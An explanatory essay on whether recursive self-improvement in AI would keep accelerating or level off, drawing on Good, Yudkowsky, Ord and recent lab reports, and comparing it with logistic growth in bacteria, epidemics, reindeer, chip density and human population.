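# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the limits to compounding growth

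## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would bound it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then speed up that research further. RSI was a thought experiment for decades. AI companies now run a partial version in which their models write code and carry out experiments for the next models, while people still decide what is worth trying.

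People who study recursive self-improvement disagree about whether it would keep accelerating. Some expect AI that improves AI to compound ever faster, because each generation is a better researcher than the last. Others expect the growth to level off, as they think all compounding growth eventually does. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026) describes both a closed loop whose improvements grow with each turn and the limits that would probably slow it at first, chiefly a shortage of computing power and competition for it from paying customers. Even *When AI builds itself*, a report published the same month by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. Anthropic adds that it has not yet seen any of them start to flatten.

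### Good's argument and the missing step

The case for ever-faster compounding goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

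Good's premises don't establish his conclusion. They do support one step, since a machine that beats every human designer can presumably build something that no human could. But an explosion needs a long series of steps, and each gain must speed up research enough to outweigh any extra work the next one requires. The premises are consistent with improvements coming either faster or slower. Suppose a new system is 10% better at research than the one before it. If the next improvement of the same size requires 5% more work than the last, it takes less time. With 20% more work, it takes longer, and if the work keeps growing at that rate, each further improvement takes longer still.

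In an earlier essay, Good (1962) supposed that engineers who had a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with a baby's "at many times the expense", and one with a baby Newton's for a "further small percentage increase in cost". They would then teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The explosion depends on that small percentage, which is easy to overlook. If going from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one multiplied the cost by another factor of a hundred, the rest of the argument would give little reason to expect an explosion.

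*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduced the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to develop better algorithms or to get faster or more computers. The paper illustrated the idea with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The pile's behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron gives rise to in the next round of fissions. While k was below 1, each adjustment of the control rod raised the neutron level temporarily before it leveled off. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

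Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the same number. A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain, so work of size w returns only log(w). An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work then gets about 6.908 back (in natural logarithms), and reinvesting that return raises it to only 6.915. A k of roughly 1 gives "combustion". On this view, the world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, it has grown roughly exponentially, and AI would gradually speed up that growth. A k far above 1 gives the explosion, which Yudkowsky went on to defend. He argued that humans have never been able to use scientific discoveries to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent.

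The comparison is imperfect because Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate beforehand at which layer of bricks the pile would go critical, while nobody has a comparable theory of cognitive algorithms, as Yudkowsky conceded. The k of AI research can also start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out.

### What counts as RSI

Authors use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for anything from modest AI help with AI research to full automation. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it most broadly, to include research in which humans still do almost all the work, research in which they do none, and loops whose gains soon shrink to nothing. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and called that RSI, so by this usage RSI had already begun. In June, Anthropic reserved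 the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said "we are not there yet". Scientific American, covering the June report, loosened the condition to systems that build their successors "with little human input".

The Hindustan Times article describes an experiment at the modest end, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He had spent months cutting the training time of a small language model to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes within a week, an 18% improvement. Among other changes, the agent picked better starting values and widened the stretch of text that the model attends to. Karpathy said that none of the changes were novel, but he had missed them. The small model could not take over the research and improve itself further, because it was only about as capable as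 GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set aside the term "recursive self-improvement" because it is used inconsistently. They ask instead whether AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it speeds up without growth in human labour or hardware. This is distinct from automation. Progress at a laboratory with no human researchers would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, while progress at a laboratory with a fixed human staff could in principle speed up.

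The wide sense of RSI is therefore more useful for a question about growth, since the loop can have effects while humans are still part of it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think-tank at Georgetown University, makes the same point in a report quoted by Hindustan Times, which says that as AI takes over a larger fraction of the research, the boost to productivity could rise tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Whether it would rise that much depends on the tasks AI has not taken over.

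As of late 2026, AI gives more than modest help with AI research but has not fully automated it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals. According to Hindustan Times, by June large models could build small ones on their own but needed human help to build other large ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimates a roughly 60% chance that an AI will create its successor without people by the end of 2028. In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. Much of the evidence about what happens inside the laboratories, including Anthropic's figures, comes from the laboratories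 themselves.

### What the loop improves and what it uses up

Much of the work on RSI concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed to reach a given AI capability halves. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings, or about one every nine months.

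The loop also uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute goes into producing a finished model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, which teach researchers something but do not directly produce a model for release. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it runs, whether it is answering a customer or working as an AI researcher. All three draw on the same stock of chips. Software can in principle improve overnight, but expanding that stock requires factories to make the chips and data centres, with land and electricity, to run them. An AI that is better at research may therefore produce ideas faster than it can test them on the available chips.

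### Growth rates and doublings

A growth rate is a proportional increase per unit of time. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, which is about ten years at a growth rate of 7% a year. In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In sub-exponential growth, it keeps falling, so each doubling takes longer. The table shows ten doublings under each pattern, with the first always taking 12 months.

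| | Exponential: every interval 12 months | Super-exponential: each interval 20% shorter | Sub-exponential: each interval 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 2 times the start | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time to reach 32 times (5 doublings) | 60 months | 40 months | 89 months |
| Time to reach 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 120 months | 54 months | 312 months |
| Length of the tenth interval | 12 months | 1.6 months | 62 months |

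After two doublings, the patterns are within five months of one another, but after ten, the fastest and slowest are more than 21 years apart.

The shrinking intervals in the middle column never add up to more than 60 months, however many are included. If the pattern held, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. This is singular growth, which is super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. Some super-exponential growth is not singular. If the intervals were 12 months, then a half of 12, a third, a quarter and so on, ten doublings would take only 35 months, but the quantity would remain finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to follow a singular curve to its end. Such a model can still describe part of the growth well, but the real growth must depart from it before the date at which the model reaches infinity.

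Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players' strength. But Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Any score for general AI capability has a similar problem. Algorithmic efficiency is easier to interpret, because halving the computation needed for a fixed task has a clear meaning, but it measures something narrower than intelligence.

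### Three kinds of bound

"It will flatten" can describe three quite different outcomes.

The growth rate may fade without the quantity ever reaching a ceiling, as in the right-hand column of the table. One would expect this if each improvement were harder to find than the last. The quantity eventually passes every level, but this can take a long time. On the same pattern, the ten doublings after the first ten would take another 161 years. Ord notes that in the standard economic models of research, diminishing returns alone slow growth but never stop it, though he regards this as a by-product of the simple equations that economists prefer.

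A cap on speed lets the growth rate rise for a while, then stops it from rising further. Ord finds one such cap particularly likely, a minimum generation time, which is the shortest time that one full turn of the loop can take. Once turns cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential if each turn adds the same proportion, or linear if each adds the same amount. Fermi's pile shows how much the length of a turn matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same return per round, a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

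A ceiling is a level that growth approaches but cannot pass. It is the only one of the three bounds that produces an S-curve. In the logistic curve, the simplest case, a braking term is too small to notice at first but cancels growth near the top. Ord lists many possible ceilings on AI, from the limits of intelligence itself to flaws in the system that started the process. An explosion could stall early, or it could reach a level so high that the ceiling would hardly matter in practice.

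One process can meet more than one of these bounds. Ord sketches a loop in which growth starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it later levels off below a ceiling. Predictions of acceleration and of an S-curve would therefore both be right about this loop, but at different times.

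Even within bounds like these, AI could improve a great deal in a short time. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year while people do the research, that AI cuts the doubling time to one month but no further, and that the ceiling is a million times above the level at which this fast phase begins. A million is about twenty doublings, which would take about twenty years at the human pace. With the one-month limit, a logistic curve would pass half its ceiling after about twenty months. Faster progress could also be dangerous without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord observes that a simple tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year, and that safety research and public deliberation might not speed up with it.

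## Why does compounding growth in nature usually end in an S-curve?

Anything that copies itself grows faster the more of it there is. But copying uses up food, space or raw material, or pollutes the surroundings, so each new copy makes the next one a little harder to produce. The logistic curve is the simplest outcome of these two effects. It rests on specific assumptions about what growth consumes, and we can check whether a given process meets them.

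### The logistic equation

Take a flask of broth with a few bacteria in it. Suppose that a cell divides at a rate proportional to the food left in the flask, and that every new cell takes the same amount of food to make. Let N be the number of cells, and K the number there will be once all the food has gone into making them. At any moment, the remaining food is enough for K − N more cells. The number of new cells per hour is then proportional both to N, the cells that can divide, and to K − N, the cells still to come:

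dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Here dN/dt is the increase in N per unit of time, K is the ceiling, and g is the growth rate per cell when there are too few cells to reduce the food much. The part in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. While it is close to 1, growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of 0.693/g. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. At any moment, the growth rate per cell is g(1 − N/K), which falls linearly as the population rises.

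The Soviet biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), described the bracket as the relative number of "still vacant places". This phrase also covers limits other than food. Suppose that nothing runs out, but each cell's waste lowers the growth rate of all the cells by a small amount c. The growth rate is then g − cN, which gives the logistic equation again, with K = g/c. Growth stops when the population reaches K, even if the flask is still full of food.

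*Verhulst's logistic curve* gives a short way to solve the equation. Instead of following N, it follows the ratio of vacant to occupied places, (K − N)/N. This ratio decays exponentially at the rate g, which means that it halves in every doubling time. Solving for N gives the S-curve itself, where N₀ is the number of cells at the start and t is the time since then:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) e^(−gt))

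Suppose one cell doubles every hour in a flask with room for a million, so g is 0.693 per hour. The ratio of vacant to occupied places starts at 999,999 to one and halves every hour, so it reaches one to one, the midpoint of the curve, after 19.9 hours.

| Share of the ceiling | Time | Growth rate, compared with the start | New cells per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 hours | 99% | 6,900 |
| 10% | 16.8 hours | 90% | 62,000 |
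| 50% | 19.9 hours | 50% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 23.1 hours | 10% | 62,000 |
| 99% | 26.6 hours | 1% | 6,900 |

During the first 13 hours, noticing any slowdown would require measuring the growth rate to within 1%. Most of the bend happens in the roughly six hours the population takes to grow from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The number of new cells per hour keeps rising until the midpoint, even though the growth rate has been falling since the first division. Raising the ceiling from a million cells to a billion would delay the midpoint by only ten hours.

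### From Malthus to Pearl and Reed

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population grows geometrically while its food supply grows only arithmetically, but he gave no equation for the checks that must follow. Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician who had read Malthus, supplied one in 1838 by subtracting a braking term from the equation for exponential growth. His second paper, in 1845, introduced the name "logistic". According to Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, that paper also changed the equation so that growth is purely exponential for a definite time before the braking begins.

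Pearl and Reed (1920) arrived at the logistic curve independently in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*. According to *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, they fitted it to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910, before the 1920 results were available.

### Reactions and epidemics

The logistic equation also applies outside biology. In an autocatalytic reaction, a product speeds up its own formation. For example, one molecule of X might turn one molecule of a raw material into a second X. The reaction rate is then proportional to the amount of X times the amount of raw material. Because each new X uses up one molecule of raw material, the two amounts always add up to the same total, K, and the equation is the same as for the bacteria.

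In an epidemic, the stock is the people who can still catch the disease. Suppose nobody recovers and each infected person would infect b others per day if everyone else were susceptible. When I people in a population of P are infected, only a fraction 1 − I/P of the people they meet can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people grows as dI/dt = bI(1 − I/P). The ceiling is the whole population.

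Recovery lowers the ceiling. If a fraction c of infected people recover each day and can catch the disease again, the infected share levels off at 1 − c/b, which is half the population when b is 0.5 and c is 0.25. At that level, each infected person infects an average of exactly one other before recovering. This average corresponds to k in Fermi's pile, except that the epidemic lowers it to 1 by reducing the number of susceptible people. If c is larger than b, the average starts below 1 and the disease dies out.

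The physician Ronald Ross published equations for malaria in 1908 and 1911 that Gause regarded as the first mathematical treatment of the struggle for existence. Ross calculated new human infections by multiplying the number of infective mosquito bites by the share of people who were still healthy, and new mosquito infections by multiplying the number of bites on infected people by the share of mosquitoes that were still uninfected. With enough mosquitoes, the infected share of the human population settles at a fixed level regardless of the initial number of cases, but with fewer than about 40 mosquitoes per person, it tends to zero.

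If people become immune when they recover, the number of current cases rises and then falls, and only the total number of people ever infected follows an S-curve. Suppose each of the first cases infects two others. Current cases then peak when half the population has caught the disease. But the people who are ill at the peak keep infecting others, so about 80% catch it before the epidemic ends.

### Gause's cultures

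Gause tested the equation on *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. He put five in each of several small tubes, along with half a cubic centimetre of food medium, and counted them daily for six days. The averages of 63 counts rose quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off towards the fourth day.

The logistic curve that Gause fitted to the averages has a ceiling of 375 animals and a growth rate, g, of 2.309 per day, or a tenfold increase each day without crowding. It passes through 20 animals on the first day, 137 on the second, 319 on the third and 369 on the fourth. The population achieved 94.5% of its potential growth on the first day and only 1.6% on the fourth. The curve fits less well at the start. Extended back one more day, it begins with about two animals, but Gause had put in five, so the early growth was probably slower than the equation implies.

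Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence of what caused the slowdown. Gause warned that the S-shaped growth of yeast looked just like the curve of an autocatalytic reaction, but that this did not prove the two had anything in common. To find out what stops growth, one has to change the suspected limit and see whether growth levels off at a different point.

Richards had done this with yeast in 1928. He left one culture alone, and it followed the usual S-curve. In another he replaced the medium every three hours, and the yeast grew exponentially throughout. The first culture still had plenty of sugar when it stopped growing. Its growth was limited by alcohol, the yeast's own waste product, which killed the young buds as they separated from their mother cells. When Richards added 1.2% alcohol to fresh medium, the yeast reached only 65% of its normal maximum. Klem used a different medium and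 found no such effect from small amounts of alcohol, but the results from Gause's own cultures agreed with Richards's.

Gause's comparison of two yeast species is even better evidence. Without air, the first reached a volume of 13.0 units and the second only 5.8. But the second produced more than twice as much alcohol per unit of volume. Multiplying each species' volume by its alcohol per unit shows that both stopped growing at nearly the same alcohol concentration, 1.47% and 1.43%. The same limit therefore produced two different maximum volumes. When the two species grew together without air, however, the second held back the first by more than its alcohol could explain, and Gause suspected other waste products.

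To make food the limit for *Paramecium*, he replaced the medium daily, kept its acidity steady and supplied a fixed ration of bacteria. Doubling the ration roughly doubled the ceiling, from 64 to 137 volume units for *P. caudatum* and from 105 to 195 for its smaller relative *P. aurelia*. Because fresh food kept arriving, the animals could stay at their ceiling instead of starving once they reached it.

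A population's ceiling also depends on what else uses the same supply. When Gause grew *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* in one tube on the smaller ration, they were consuming all the food by the fifth day, and *P. caudatum* had reached only about 25 units instead of the 64 it reached alone. Each day he removed a sample to count, which freed some food for the rest. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster and took more than its share of that food, and eventually *P. caudatum* disappeared.

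### Why the pattern is so common

Exponential growth soon reaches impossible sizes. If a cell weighing a trillionth of a gram doubled every hour, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in five and a half days. Some essential input has to run short long before then, and a shortage of any one is enough to stop the growth. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whom Gause quotes, pointed out that the materials of life are abundant in air, water and soil, and that living things compete instead for the usable energy in sunlight.

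Adding more of the scarce input extends growth only for a while. A tenfold increase allows a little over three more doublings, provided nothing else runs short first. Gause saw something similar when he let some air into his yeast cultures, so that the cells could get part of their energy without making alcohol. The maximum population rose by more than half for one species and more than doubled for the other, but alcohol still stopped the growth of both.

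This argument shows that exponential growth has to end, but not that it must end in a logistic curve. The growth rate may fall earlier or later than the logistic equation implies. The population may overshoot its ceiling, collapse, or raise the ceiling.

### Curves that bend elsewhere

The logistic curve is symmetrical and steepest at exactly half its ceiling. Both properties come from the assumption that every additional cell reduces the growth rate per cell by the same amount. In the Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe human mortality, every doubling of the population reduces that rate by the same amount. The first few doublings therefore reduce it as much as the last few, so the slowdown starts immediately.

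The botanist F. J. Richards (not the Richards of the yeast experiments) proposed a more flexible family of curves. In one form, the crowding term has an exponent, so the growth rate is g(1 − (N/K)^θ). When θ is 1, this is the logistic curve. When θ is higher, growth continues at almost full speed for longer and then stops more abruptly. The table compares the curves for a population that starts with one cell and has a ceiling of one million.

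| | Gompertz | Logistic | Richards, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at 1% of the ceiling, compared with the start | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| At 10% of the ceiling | 17% | 90% | 100% |
| At 50% of the ceiling | 5% | 50% | 94% |
| At 90% of the ceiling | 0.8% | 10% | 34% |
| Level at which the curve is steepest | 37% of the ceiling | 50% | 67% |

All three are S-curves with the same ceiling, but someone watching only the growth rate would get very different amounts of warning of it. The curves of real populations also differ in shape. Gause's yeast population rose more steeply than it levelled off, although he considered the difference small enough to ignore.

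### Delays and overshoot

In the logistic equation, crowding slows growth immediately, but in nature the effect is often delayed, for example when animals eat the plants that would have fed next year's young. If the growth rate depends on the population's past size, the population can pass its ceiling before crowding stops its growth. It then shrinks, and may fall below the ceiling before it recovers.

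A given delay is more likely to cause overshoot when growth is fast, because the effect depends on the length of the delay multiplied by g. When the product is below about 0.37, the population still approaches its ceiling smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots and then settles through shrinking swings. Above 1.57, the swings never die out. The cells that double every hour would overshoot if the delay exceeded about 32 minutes, and would keep swinging indefinitely if it exceeded about two hours and 16 minutes. If they doubled once a day, the same delays would hardly affect them.

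When a population grows in separate generations, crowding affects growth with a delay, because each generation's size depends on how crowded the previous one was. ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) describes the simplest version. If x is the population as a fraction of a fixed maximum, the next generation is mx(1 − x), where m measures how fast the population multiplies. With m at 2.8, the population settles at one level. At 3.2, it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. For many values between about 3.6 and 4, it is chaotic, meaning it never repeats itself and a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course. The ecologist Robert May made this equation famous in a 1976 paper in *Nature*.

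One of Gause's species, *Stylonychia pustulata*, also failed to level off at its maximum; its numbers fell and then stayed at a lower level. Some of the bacteria it fed on remained uneaten each day, so food was apparently not the limit. Gause attributed the fall to waste products but did not establish how they caused it.

### Collapse on St Matthew Island

The logistic equation also assumes that a population can stay at its ceiling, which is reasonable when food arrives steadily. But a population that lives off a store of food can grow well beyond the number that new food could support, and it has to shrink when the store runs out.

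The best-known example is a herd of reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea, which began with 29 animals in 1944. The biologist David Klein put it at 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963, but found only 42 left when he returned in 1966. Those survivors died off over the next decade or so, according to *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks's Geophysical Institute. The institute's *When reindeer paradise turned purgatory* reports that Klein had seen signs of trouble in 1963, when the reindeer were eating heavily into the lichens, were smaller than on his previous visit and had fewer yearlings per adult. He concluded that the food supply, in combination with the climate, had controlled the size of the herd.

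Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), blame the weather instead. The winter of 1963–64 was one of the most severe on record in the Bering Sea, and they think snow or ice put the food out of reach. They found that the birth rate was about 60 calves per 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963, and that an earlier figure of 75 for 1957 came from the wrong sample. They also argue that a food shortage would have caused a decline over several years, while this herd died in a single winter. Such a crash doesn't require crowding, since caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic lost 83% of their number in a year when there were only 0.03 of them per square kilometre, compared with about 18 reindeer per square kilometre on St Matthew.

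Their case about the timing is persuasive, though the nearest weather station with long records was about 400 kilometres away and nobody knows how much ice there was on St Matthew itself. They also accept that the reindeer had left little of the lichen and that growth would have slowed eventually. The herd is therefore a weaker example of an exhausted stock than its fame suggests, but its growth clearly did not end in an S-curve. The herd grew by about 34% a year until 1957 and 28% a year from then to 1963, and then lost 99% of its members.

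### Raising the ceiling

Some populations change the limit on their own size. There were perhaps 5 to 10 million people twelve thousand years ago, and there are now more than 8 billion. People developed farming, industry and artificial fertiliser, each of which made it possible to feed more people.

The result depends on how fast the ceiling rises compared with the population. If K stays at twice N, the bracket in the logistic equation stays at one half, and the population grows exponentially at half of g. If K rises faster than N, the growth rate increases, although it cannot exceed g. If K rises more slowly, N closes in on it until the two grow at the same pace, and N levels off only if K stops rising. Predicting an S-curve therefore requires knowing whether growth itself helps to raise the ceiling, and by how much, not just that the ceiling is finite at one moment.

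### What the mechanism requires

An S-curve needs either a finite stock that growth uses up or a crowding effect that strengthens with size until it brings the growth rate to zero. Suppose instead that crowding halves the growth rate per member at a certain population size, cuts it to a third at twice that size, to a quarter at three times that size, and so on. In the long run, the population then gains about the same number of members every hour, without any ceiling.

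If a fixed fraction of the same population also dies every hour, the population does have a ceiling, at the size where new members only replace the dead. All living things need upkeep and eventually die, which helps explain why growth that merely becomes harder so often stops in biology. A better algorithm doesn't need food or wear out, so predicting a ceiling for AI research requires identifying something that the research uses up or crowds, and showing that its supply cannot keep pace with the growth.

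## Have technologies and economies followed S-curves?

Many individual technologies have followed S-curves, levelling off when they filled their market or reached the physical limits of their design. But a series of such technologies can add up to exponential growth that lasts for decades. The human population also grew faster and faster over most of the past million years.

### Single technologies

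Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described how a new product replaces an old one that does the same job. In their model, the ratio of new sales to old sales grows exponentially. If the new product starts with 5% of the market, a ratio of 1 to 19, and the ratio doubles every two years, it reaches half the market after about eight and a half years and 95% after 17. Its market share follows the logistic equation, because its percentage growth slows as fewer customers are left to switch. Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

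However, a good fit is weak evidence of a limit to growth, because a market share can't exceed 100%, while total sales and the quality of the new product could both grow exponentially throughout the substitution. A third product may also start to replace the second before the second has finished replacing the first. Later researchers extended the model to allow for this, so that they could track wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power competing in one energy market.

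A technology's performance can level off even without a built-in maximum. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the product of three or four generations of engine. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared the limits of propellers, then turbojets took over and improved until they neared their own limits. Ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air, reached about 3,500 km/h. This account is simplified, since the SR-71, which set the current record in 1976, had engines that were part turbojet and part ramjet.

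The engines had physical limits, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record as a whole stopped rising because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown about twice as fast in 1967, so higher speeds were physically possible.

### How S-curves add up

If each new technology arrives after the same interval and multiplies performance by the same factor, the long-run trend is exponential even though every technology levels off. *The real cost of sequencing* explains Moore's law this way, along with the roughly yearly doubling of hard drive storage density. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He put the interval at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975.

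Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for separate S-curves in the growth of chip density. They took the densest chip of each year between 1959 and 2013 from Intel and Fairchild, where Moore worked before Intel. They counted transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip, because a manufacturer can also add transistors by making the chip bigger. They found six waves of growth. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for three years or more.

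Burg and Ausubel link most of the waves to particular inventions. The earliest began with the flat transistor, which manufacturers could print onto silicon with light, and the latest with printing by deep-ultraviolet laser. The waves lasted nine years on average. A tenfold increase every nine years is a doubling about every 33 months, the same rate they found by fitting a simple exponential to the data from 1973 onwards.

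The count of six S-curves is less certain than the general pattern. Burg and Ausubel searched the data for steep stretches followed by flat ones, then fitted an S-curve to each. The six curves have 18 adjustable parameters, for at most 55 yearly values. On a score that penalises extra parameters, two long S-curves beat the exponential model by 14 points, but six short ones beat two long ones by only 6 points. Some of the flat stretches may also reflect business decisions, since a company wants to earn back its investment in one process before it pays for the next.

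A technology can therefore level off without the long-run trend levelling off too. Predicting the trend also requires knowing when the technology's successor will arrive and how large a gain it will bring. The trend slows if successors arrive further apart or bring smaller gains.

### The price of each doubling

Companies kept producing successors to the early chip technologies by putting more and more people to work on them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about every ten years over roughly four decades. Factories also became more expensive. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of building a chip plant doubles about every four years, which would be a thousandfold increase in forty years.

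The exponential growth of chip density therefore depended on exponential growth in research. If density doubled 20 times in those four decades, each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the one before, and density would have grown slower than exponentially.

Whether ideas became "harder to find" depends on what counts as one idea. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips roughly 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors per square millimetre as the first did. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change the growth rate, which depends on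 the work needed for each proportional gain.

The wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find is also disputed. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that firms now get more patents per unit of research input, but grow less than they used to for a given growth in patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. Neither weakens the result for chips much, because that result is based on a direct measure of density rather than on patents or sales.

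### More people, more ideas, more people

If growth can be exponential only while the number of researchers grows exponentially, it needs a source of new researchers. For most of history, that source was growth itself. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, described this as a two-step loop.

A larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can benefit from each one because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves.

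Better technology then supports more people. Kremer assumed, as Malthus had, that when technology improved, the population grew until income per person fell back to its old level. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds a little less to output, which limits population growth. If land accounts for about a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

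Together, the two steps make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size. If N is the population and h is a constant, then:

dN/dt = hN²

Here the growth rate rises in proportion to N, whereas in the logistic equation it falls as N rises. The solution is N = 1/(h(T − t)), where T is the date when the population would become infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes half the time remaining before T.

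The table gives Kremer's population figures for selected periods, with the growth rates and doubling times that follow from them.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 300,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million | 0.0375% | 1,850 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 million | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1800 to 1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 120 years |
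| 1960 to 1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 to 1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Across the whole record, each additional billion people went with an increase of about 0.52 percentage points in annual growth.

The loop can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. Kremer also considered a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to the level of technology instead of a fixed percentage. With a constant population, technology would then grow more and more slowly in percentage terms. But the population grows, and the number of inventors rises fast enough to outweigh this slowdown. A population eight times as large still grows four times as fast.

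Population and technology might have grown together because of some other cause, so Kremer looked for places that differed in population but could not have had contact. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. The larger regions presumably started with more people. By 1500, the larger regions also had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia, and last the Tasmanians, who lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier.

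If technology were unrelated to land area, the four inhabited regions would have ranked in this order one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions are very few, and they differ in much more than size. Kremer's equation also fits the Americas poorly. When he set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, less than a sixth of the estimate he used.

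### Infinite population in November 2026

Three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had fitted nearly the same curve in 1960 without an economic model. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit estimated the population in a given year as about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and they announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer and Roodman (whose model is described later in this section) both take the date as a joke. The formula gives about 200 billion people at the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

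The population kept up with the forecast for a quarter of a century after population growth began to slow. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. It had built up a lead in the 1960s, when it grew by 2.0% a year and the formula required only about 1.6%. By 1985, growth was down to about 1.8%, and the formula required 2.4%.

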